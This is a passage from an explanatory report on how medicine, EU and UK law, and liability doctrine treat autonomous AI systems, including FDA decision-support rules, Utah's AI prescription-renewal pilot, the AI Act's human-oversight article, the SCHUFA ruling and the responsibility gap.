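The independent review test concerns what the doctor can know. If a program names a drug without giving reasons, the FDA may regulate it as a device even though a doctor has to approve every prescription. A program that shows the guideline it applied and the test results it used is more likely to avoid this regulation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The CPT levels, by contrast, concern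 who can start or stop an action, and a doctor might have that power without knowing much about why the software recommended the action.

Until the FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026, it held that software could avoid regulation only if it offered a list of options. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The doctor must still act in either case, but accepting one suggestion takes less thought than choosing from a list, so automation bias becomes more of a concern.

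Software for urgent decisions remains a problem for its makers. Covington, another law firm, explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA now treats urgency as part of the test of independent review. A doctor who has thirty seconds to respond to an alarm may not be able to check its basis, however clearly the software displays it. The agency still has not specified which decisions are "time critical". An alarm for cardiac arrest or advice about long-term cholesterol treatment would be easy to classify, but a warning that a patient may develop an infection overnight would be harder.

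In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger report that the FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The revised guidance focuses on software for professionals, and Covington notes that it does not address decision support for patients. The FDA's other digital health policies still apply to devices that patients use themselves.

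### Diagnosis with and without a doctor

A program can be excellent at diagnosis without having the authority to act on what it finds. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study from the journal *Science* in which Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

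MAI-DxO worked through these cases by itself, so it had considerable task autonomy. But no real patient was tested or treated as a result. If a hospital used such a system to advise its doctors, the system would fit level I of the CPT scheme at most. Connecting it to the hospital's ordering system would raise its level without improving its diagnoses.

Software has been diagnosing diabetic eye disease in clinics since 2018. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and many patients do not see an eye specialist regularly. With a system called IDx-DR, a clinic staff member photographs the retina. The software then recommends either seeing a specialist or repeating the test in twelve months, without needing a doctor to interpret the photographs.

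Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten American clinics. The staff who took the pictures had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both figures exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

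The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had allowed a device to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The company now sells it as LumineticsCore. American clinics can bill for automated retinal tests under a dedicated CPT code, which the 2025 edition of the appendix gives as its example of an autonomous service.

A positive result from this test has no effect unless somebody arranges an appointment and the patient goes, but a negative result takes effect without further action, since the patient goes home and no specialist looks at their eyes for a year. About one in eight people with significant disease in the trial would have received a false negative. Level I leaves the doctor to carry out the software's recommendation, so it gives little protection when the recommendation is to do nothing.

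The same is true of software that reports normal chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues a final report when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal and leaves every other image to a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated its possible effect by running it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and comparing its results with the judgement of specialist chest radiologists.

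ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, while the hospitals' radiology reports had identified only about 72%. But the software achieved this by clearing X-rays only when it had high confidence that they were normal. It cleared just 120 of the 429 normal images, which would have cut radiologists' total workload by about 8%.

The ten abnormal X-rays that ChestLink missed look more serious from the patient's side, because about one in thirteen of its 130 "normal" reports would have been wrong. Only one of the ten images showed a critical abnormality, and the radiologists who wrote the original reports had also missed many findings. Still, once the software has cleared an image, no radiologist has a chance to notice what it overlooked unless the patient gets worse or a hospital audits old cases.

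### A robot that completed one step of an operation

Errors in surgery can be harder to reverse. Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics—Regulatory, ethical, and legal considerations for increasing levels of autonomy*, proposed six levels for surgical robots:

- **Level 0, no autonomy.** The robot follows the surgeon's commands.
- **Level 1, robot assistance.** It guides or steadies the surgeon's movements, but the surgeon keeps continuous control.
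- **Level 2, task autonomy.** It carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts. The surgeon might indicate where a row of stitches should go, then watch the robot sew it.
- **Level 3, conditional autonomy.** It proposes ways to do the task, and the surgeon selects or approves one.
- **Level 4, high autonomy.** It makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision.
- **Level 5, full autonomy.** It performs an entire operation without needing a person.

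The level 2 label, "task autonomy," is used more narrowly than usual, since a level 4 robot also performs tasks by itself. The definition of level 5, like the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, does not specify whether anyone could stop the machine.

*SRT-H*, a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, describes a robot system that performed one step of gallbladder removal on organs from dead pigs. The step consists of 17 tasks and involves finding the duct and artery attached to the gallbladder, clipping them and cutting between the clips. The researchers trained the system on recordings of people doing the same work. One part of the software chooses the next instruction in ordinary language, such as to grasp the duct, and another turns it into movements. If the robot misses its grip, the first part can issue a correction.

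The robot completed the step on all eight gallbladders in the test without human intervention. Level 2 seems the closest fit, because people chose the operation and assigned the robot a defined part of it. The robot did more than the stitching machine in Yang and colleagues' example, since it chose each instruction and recovered from its own mistakes. But it did not remove a gallbladder from start to finish, and it did not decide whether anyone needed surgery, a decision that would have brought it closer to level 4.

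Eight successes are also too few to show that the system is safe. A robot that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Living patients breathe and bleed, which makes them harder to operate on than an organ on a table. The researchers could stop the robot at any point, and so could a surgeon supervising it in a hospital, but the surgeon might not stop it before it cut the wrong duct.

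### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software may renew prescriptions for real patients. The state's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes it as the first state-approved program in the United States in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but since 2024 a state office has been able to waive some rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives the company Doctronic a twelve-month waiver, which can be extended once by up to a year.

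A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or prescription label. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is still working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it refers the patient to a doctor.

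The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted medicines, including common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician, in person or remotely. They can also ask for a human doctor at any time, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample of 5–10% each month.

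In the first phase, the software makes recommendations, which fits level I of the CPT scheme. The second phase is closer to level III than level II, because no doctor can object before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. In the last phase, doctors will see at most one in ten renewals unless a patient or pharmacist raises a concern. The state can nevertheless end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and no renewal lasts longer than 90 days. People could therefore still stop the whole system, though they might not learn about a particular mistake until a patient had taken the pills.

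### What the first results measure

In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's article *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the others, which were about six or seven of every 100 requests. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious and the rest appropriate.

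Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a more favourable figure. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This suggests that some of the disagreement was between doctors. The state's slides for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, likewise report that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other.

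But the procedure could only raise the agreement rate. As far as the published description shows, a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might have objected to some that the first had approved. The doctors also judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

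The state's AI office reported no serious safety incidents in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which the software advises doctors, so the results do not yet show what happens when the software acts without one.

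Doctronic's protocol lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Utah has been stricter with later pilots. Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October the state authorised Nolla Health's software to issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that Nolla needs 95% agreement and no serious adverse events before moving to the next stage. Doctronic's 91% agreement would meet neither standard, if the companies measure agreement the same way. Bruce counted four such pilots in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026), and the state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

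### The dispute over unsupervised renewals

The best argument for the pilot is that software which asks every patient about side effects and checks every combination of drugs might be more careful than a busy doctor approving renewals. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions. The software could also improve access to care in a state where most counties are short of primary care doctors.

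Doctors reply that a renewal can require more judgement than it seems to. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's Medical Licensing Board, told reporters that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The software's questions cover new illnesses, but a patient with an ulcer may not know they have one or may not think it worth mentioning. An expiring prescription also gives doctors a reason to see patients and check for other problems, as Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out. The limit on consecutive renewals preserves some of those visits.

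In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused, explaining in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer to fears about the first phase, but a weaker one to the board's main concern, because the pilot is meant to eventually do without that review. The state did remove at least one medicine from the list, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and set up a joint working group with the board.

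The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, accepts AI to support clinicians but opposes prescription renewals that no doctor reviews at the time. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence that such renewals are safe, and argues that an AI's agreement with doctors does not prove this by itself. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that any clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight puts patients at risk. Taken literally, his statement would also count against IDx-DR, though "appropriate" leaves room for low-risk cases.

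The Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills to license medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' fears for their income and jobs. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping prescriptions to themselves, as Doctronic has in issuing them, but neither interest affects whether a particular patient should keep taking a blood thinner. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants the software to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. He thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals beforehand. Doctronic's published study had compared diagnoses in 500 telehealth consultations, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

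Federal regulators have so far left the matter largely to the states. Doctronic's executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Software that sends a prescription without a professional reviewing its basis does not appear to qualify as exempt decision support under the federal test. The FDA said in July that it had authorised no AI chatbots. The Utah agreement leaves the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

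### Who is liable when no doctor is present

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. Under the Utah agreement, a prescription may carry the name of a doctor who has never dealt with the patient. The state licensing division has promised not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber if they relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. That promise does not protect them from a lawsuit. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and preserves injured patients' right to seek any legal remedy from the company.

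It is less clear whether a patient would win in court. Stanford Law School reported in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, and the state has since listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether such a company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

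Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that licensed clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Since 2019, the AMA's policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical software should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance. The maker of IDx-DR did so voluntarily. Holding the developer liable seems fair when no clinician examines the image, since the clinic's staff could not have noticed the mistake. The policy is harder to apply at level I when a doctor could have rejected a bad recommendation, because both the developer and the doctor may have contributed to the harm.

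### The patient's autonomy

Medicine used the word "autonomy" in its own sense long before it had autonomous software. Beauchamp and Childress made respect for autonomy one of four principles of medical ethics in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They meant a patient's right to make informed decisions about their own care, including refusing it. This is close to moral autonomy, and a patient has it whether a doctor or a program recommends the treatment.

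The claim that AI will "increase autonomy" in health care is easy to misread because it could refer to patients or to software. When a patient can use software to renew a prescription at midnight, the patient may have more choice about when and how to get care, and the software does more of the work without a doctor. A supporter who praises the added choice and a doctor who worries about the unsupervised software may seem to contradict each other, although both could be right. Doctors also speak of their own professional autonomy, the freedom to use their clinical judgement, which a hospital might reduce by telling them to follow the software.

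The Utah agreement protects patients' autonomy by requiring Doctronic to tell them that they are dealing with AI and how it will use their data. Patients must acknowledge this before they start and must consent to take part. These rules would be just as useful if the software only advised a doctor.

Patients can also block a machine's conclusion, although the CPT levels count only what doctors and other professionals do. Someone who doubts an automatic prescription renewal can choose not to take the pills, even when no doctor has seen the prescription. This helps only if patients know there is a reason for doubt, and a patient with an undiagnosed ulcer doesn't. A surgical patient under anaesthetic has to decide beforehand and then depends on the people in the operating theatre to stop the robot.

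## How the law treats autonomy, automated decisions and liability

Lawmakers who want rules for AI in every field first have to define it, and many include autonomy in the definition. They often borrow the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under this definition, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

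In 2023 the OECD's member countries removed the words "human-defined" from the reference to objectives in their definition of an AI system. A program's objectives may be implicit in the data it learned from, so its engineers may not know exactly what they are. The OECD still holds that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development. It defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated the work to it. This definition describes task autonomy and doesn't address whether anyone can stop the system.

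### A low bar

The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same definition. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this as some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier definition by European experts, which also refers to systems that act "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals.

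The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require very little independence for a system to meet the autonomy condition in the EU's AI Act. A system has some independence even if a person types in the data by hand, as long as it then produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. Only systems that need full manual involvement fail the condition. The Commission released the guidelines on 6 February 2025, according to the National Law Review, and formally adopted them in July. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

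The hospital program that drafts treatment plans easily meets the Act's definition, although nothing happens to a patient until a doctor acts. A program that only suggests films would also meet it. A system does not have to learn during use, because the Act says only that it "may" adapt after deployment.

When the Commission excludes a program, it is usually because the program can't infer, in the sense of learning, reasoning or modelling, rather than because it lacks autonomy. It excludes spreadsheets, for example, and software that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. It also excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions by rules its programmers supplied, which is surprising because such a program chooses every move by itself. The OECD, by contrast, uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example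 of an AI system that works out good moves by reasoning from rules that engineers gave it.

The Conventus Law article *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* calls the EU definition opaque and says the guidelines make it even less clear. The chess example supports that criticism. The vagueness matters less in practice because most systems that count as AI face no requirements under the Act. The demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what people use a system for, such as hiring or law enforcement.

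### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). This duty falls on providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy, so a provider that gives a system more task autonomy may have to do more to keep it under human control.

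The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware of automation bias. They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to intervene, or to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

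These requirements cover knowing what a system is doing, changing its course and stopping it. They barely cover the other part of human control, setting the system's aim, because the provider has already specified an intended purpose. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a particular system doesn't need every item.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out the other requirements that high-risk systems must meet besides human oversight, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Human oversight under Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist despite these requirements. Overseers may therefore face problems that engineers could not solve, and it is hard for an inspector to check whether they are ready. Testing a stop button, for example, is easier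 than establishing whether a tired employee remains aware of automation bias.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate. The rule keeps the match a recommendation, which makes a false match less likely to lead to an arrest but doesn't make the system easier to stop.

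None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

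The delay could exempt some older systems from the rules indefinitely. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Annex III includes credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so a private lender that installs a credit-scoring program in the autumn of 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to meet Article 14.

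### When a car travels "autonomously"

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines autonomy more narrowly. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it instead of an individual, and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". The first condition describes performing a task independently. The second comes close to operating beyond human control, because nobody is ready to correct the vehicle at once.

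The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), state that a vehicle is not capable of travelling autonomously if a person has to watch it and be ready to intervene to keep it safe or legal. A test car with an alert safety driver is therefore not travelling autonomously, even if the driver never touches the controls. The same car, making the same journey with the same software, is travelling autonomously if the driver is reading a newspaper. Under the American weapons directive, by contrast, a ship's gun counts as autonomous even while an operator supervises it.

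A vehicle can meet the second condition and still be within human control, because the condition concerns what people are doing rather than what they are able to do. The person with the newspaper can put it down and take the wheel. The Act also defines "control" as control of the vehicle's motion, which is much narrower than human control. A passenger who has chosen the destination and can tell the car to pull over doesn't control it in the Act's sense.

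Because no one is watching the road, the Act provides other means of control. It divides self-driving features into two kinds. A "user-in-charge" feature drives for part of a journey, for example on a motorway, and a person must be able to drive the rest. If that person needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand". It must give them enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. With a "no-user-in-charge" feature, as in an airport shuttle, no passenger needs to be able to drive, so the Act lets ministers license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and the explanatory notes suggest that someone might then switch the feature off remotely.

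While a self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity faces civil sanctions instead. The immunity ends when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out. Insurers compensate people the vehicle injures. A practical reason for the strict definition is that if the law called a car autonomous while it still needed a person to watch the road, it would be unclear whether the person or the company was responsible for a crash.

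Most of the Act has yet to take effect. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) reports that rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026 and that the rest should follow from late 2027. A new pilot scheme gives companies their first lawful way to run commercial services without a safety driver, whom earlier trials required at all times. Companies in the scheme must report collisions and other safety incidents within 24 hours. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that ten draft principles were open for comment until 9 September 2026. Regulations restricting certain marketing terms for automated vehicles take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to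 the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

Firlej and Taeihagh found a similar contrast between weapons and cars in the United States. The Pentagon's directive required human judgment, while the Department of Transportation, in its automated vehicle policy AV 3.0, stopped assuming that a vehicle needs a human driver. They link this contrast to public attitudes. Many people fear that autonomous weapons will take life-and-death decisions away from humans, but hope that driverless cars will improve people's lives.

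### The credit score that counted as a decision

A self-driving car moves without anyone's approval, but many programs only produce a number for someone else to use. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Whether this right applies to such a number depends on whether the number is a decision. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

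A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore allows a good deal of task autonomy as long as people can get a machine's decision corrected afterwards.

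Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee approve each result. Human involvement must be meaningful, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, an American delegation similarly told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

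The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts, and sells these scores to banks and other businesses. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied information and its customers decided whether to lend.

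On this view, a score is only a recommendation. But the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It considered three conditions:

- **A decision.** The court interpreted the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
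- **Solely automated.** Nobody at SCHUFA worked out the score by hand.
- **A significant effect.** According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost every case if the score was too low.

The court was worried about a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, a rejected applicant could not use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score. The bank would have a duty to explain it but could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

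After the SCHUFA judgment, it is hard to tell from a program alone whether its output is a recommendation or a decision. If one bank follows a score almost automatically and another treats it as one of ten factors, the same score may be a decision for the first bank's customers and a recommendation for the second's. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a recommendation becomes a decision when it is applied without human intervention. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, a bank employee may have read and considered the score before signing the refusal.

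Agencies like SCHUFA may be unable to tell whether they comply with the law, because that depends on how their customers use the scores. The court also set no threshold for "draws strongly". A very high rate of agreement with a program can't settle the matter, because the program may usually be right. The doctors in Utah's pilot, for example, accepted most of the software's recommended renewals but were prepared to question the rest. A more revealing test is how a bank treats a reliable customer with a steady job but a poor score. If the loan officer never makes an exception, the score determines the outcome, even when the officer formally makes the decision.

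Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to software that the public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The service argued that its counsellors made the final decisions about support. The court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if the counsellors drew strongly on it, and sent the case back to a lower court.

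In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, but a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

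A credit score could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR but not Article 14 of the AI Act. Many credit scores rely on logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and the Commission's guidelines appear to place some uses of it outside the definition of AI. The choice of method matters little to an applicant who is refused. Article 14 aims to let the lender's staff catch a mistake, while Article 22 lets the applicant challenge one later.

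In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider reform of the GDPR and other digital laws. Governments disagreed about the package and postponed a vote planned for 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Britain has already changed its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. That wording fits the bank's decision in the SCHUFA case well, but it is less clear whether the agency's score would also count as a decision.

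### The responsibility gap

Suppose a machine decides and someone is hurt. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may then be nobody whom one could justly hold responsible. The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. Some machines learn, so the rules they act on come partly from experience instead of from a programmer.
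3. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what such a machine will do.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.

If all four are true, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't work for them.

Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), adding the moral premise that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it. He then ruled out the three obvious candidates. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they can't foresee every choice it makes. The commanding officer gave the order, but if the machine chooses its own targets, it seems unfair to blame the officer for those choices. The machine can't suffer,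 so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, whom officers can't fully control but who aren't fully responsible for what they do.

The argument for the gap needs a machine whose behaviour is hard to foresee, and both philosophers attributed that unpredictability to autonomy. Lack of control alone does not produce the gap. Soldiers can't call back a landmine they have laid, but hardly anyone thinks this makes them less responsible for its victims, because they knew what a mine does. Task autonomy alone isn't enough either, since a thermostat works independently but is predictable.

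The usual reply denies the first premise, or at least a demanding version of it. People can be answerable for what a machine does without controlling or predicting each action, because they chose to use it. If they knew that its behaviour was unpredictable, they knew the most important fact about the risk they were taking. The law has long held people liable for damage caused by acts they didn't control. The keeper of a tiger must usually pay for the injuries it causes, however carefully the keeper locked the cage, and an employer must pay for many of the mistakes that employees make at work.

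EU law now applies this reasoning to products that learn. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Matthias presented this ability as a reason why manufacturers can't be responsible, but the directive treats it as a design choice for which they must answer.

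This reply works well for compensation but less well for blame, because making a company pay does not show that anyone there did wrong, and serious crimes usually require intent or at least recklessness. If engineers tested a delivery robot thoroughly and it still knocked over a pedestrian in a way no one could reasonably have expected, it might be unjust to punish any of them. But the same is true when a properly inspected brake fails, and few people see that as a responsibility gap rather than an accident. Sparrow could answer that war is different because the weapon kills deliberately, or does something very like it, and the victim's family may reasonably refuse to call that an accident.

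There is also a risk that the wrong person will be blamed to fill the gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system over which they had little control fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. An employee who is supposed to approve hundreds of credit refusals a day could easily be blamed in this way. The British rule that gives the user-in-charge immunity reduces this risk for drivers.

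### "The AI did it" as a defence

In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline in February 2024 to compensate Moffatt. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

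A California statute, AB 316, rules out a similar defence. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute defines AI in much the same words as the OECD, as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so autonomy is part of what brings a system under the law.

The law doesn't define "autonomously". A defendant who says a system acted autonomously might mean that it acted without human input, or that nobody could have stopped it. Suppose a warehouse robot plans its own route and runs into a visitor. The company can't defend itself by saying that the robot chose the route. The company presumably can't avoid liability just by adding that the robot was too fast for anyone to stop, either, if this only repeats that the robot acted without human input.

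Under AB 316, the visitor still has to prove a case against the company, for example that it was negligent. The company may argue that something else caused the injury, that the visitor was partly at fault for climbing over a barrier, or that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did. That last argument relies on part of Matthias's third premise. The company can no longer argue that the machine was responsible, but it can argue that its staff could not have known what the machine would do. This seems reasonable in a law based on fault, though it means that an injured person may have the most trouble winning when a system's behaviour is hardest to predict.

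A draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act, might give such people more help. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. These are the actions for which a developer would be most tempted to blame the machine. AB 316 only removes that excuse, whereas the draft would determine who has to pay. However, the draft's clause concerns developers, while AB 316 also applies to businesses that modify or use AI. The draft has one Republican backer. It would leave stronger state laws in place, so Californians could presumably still rely on AB 316.

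### Electronic persons

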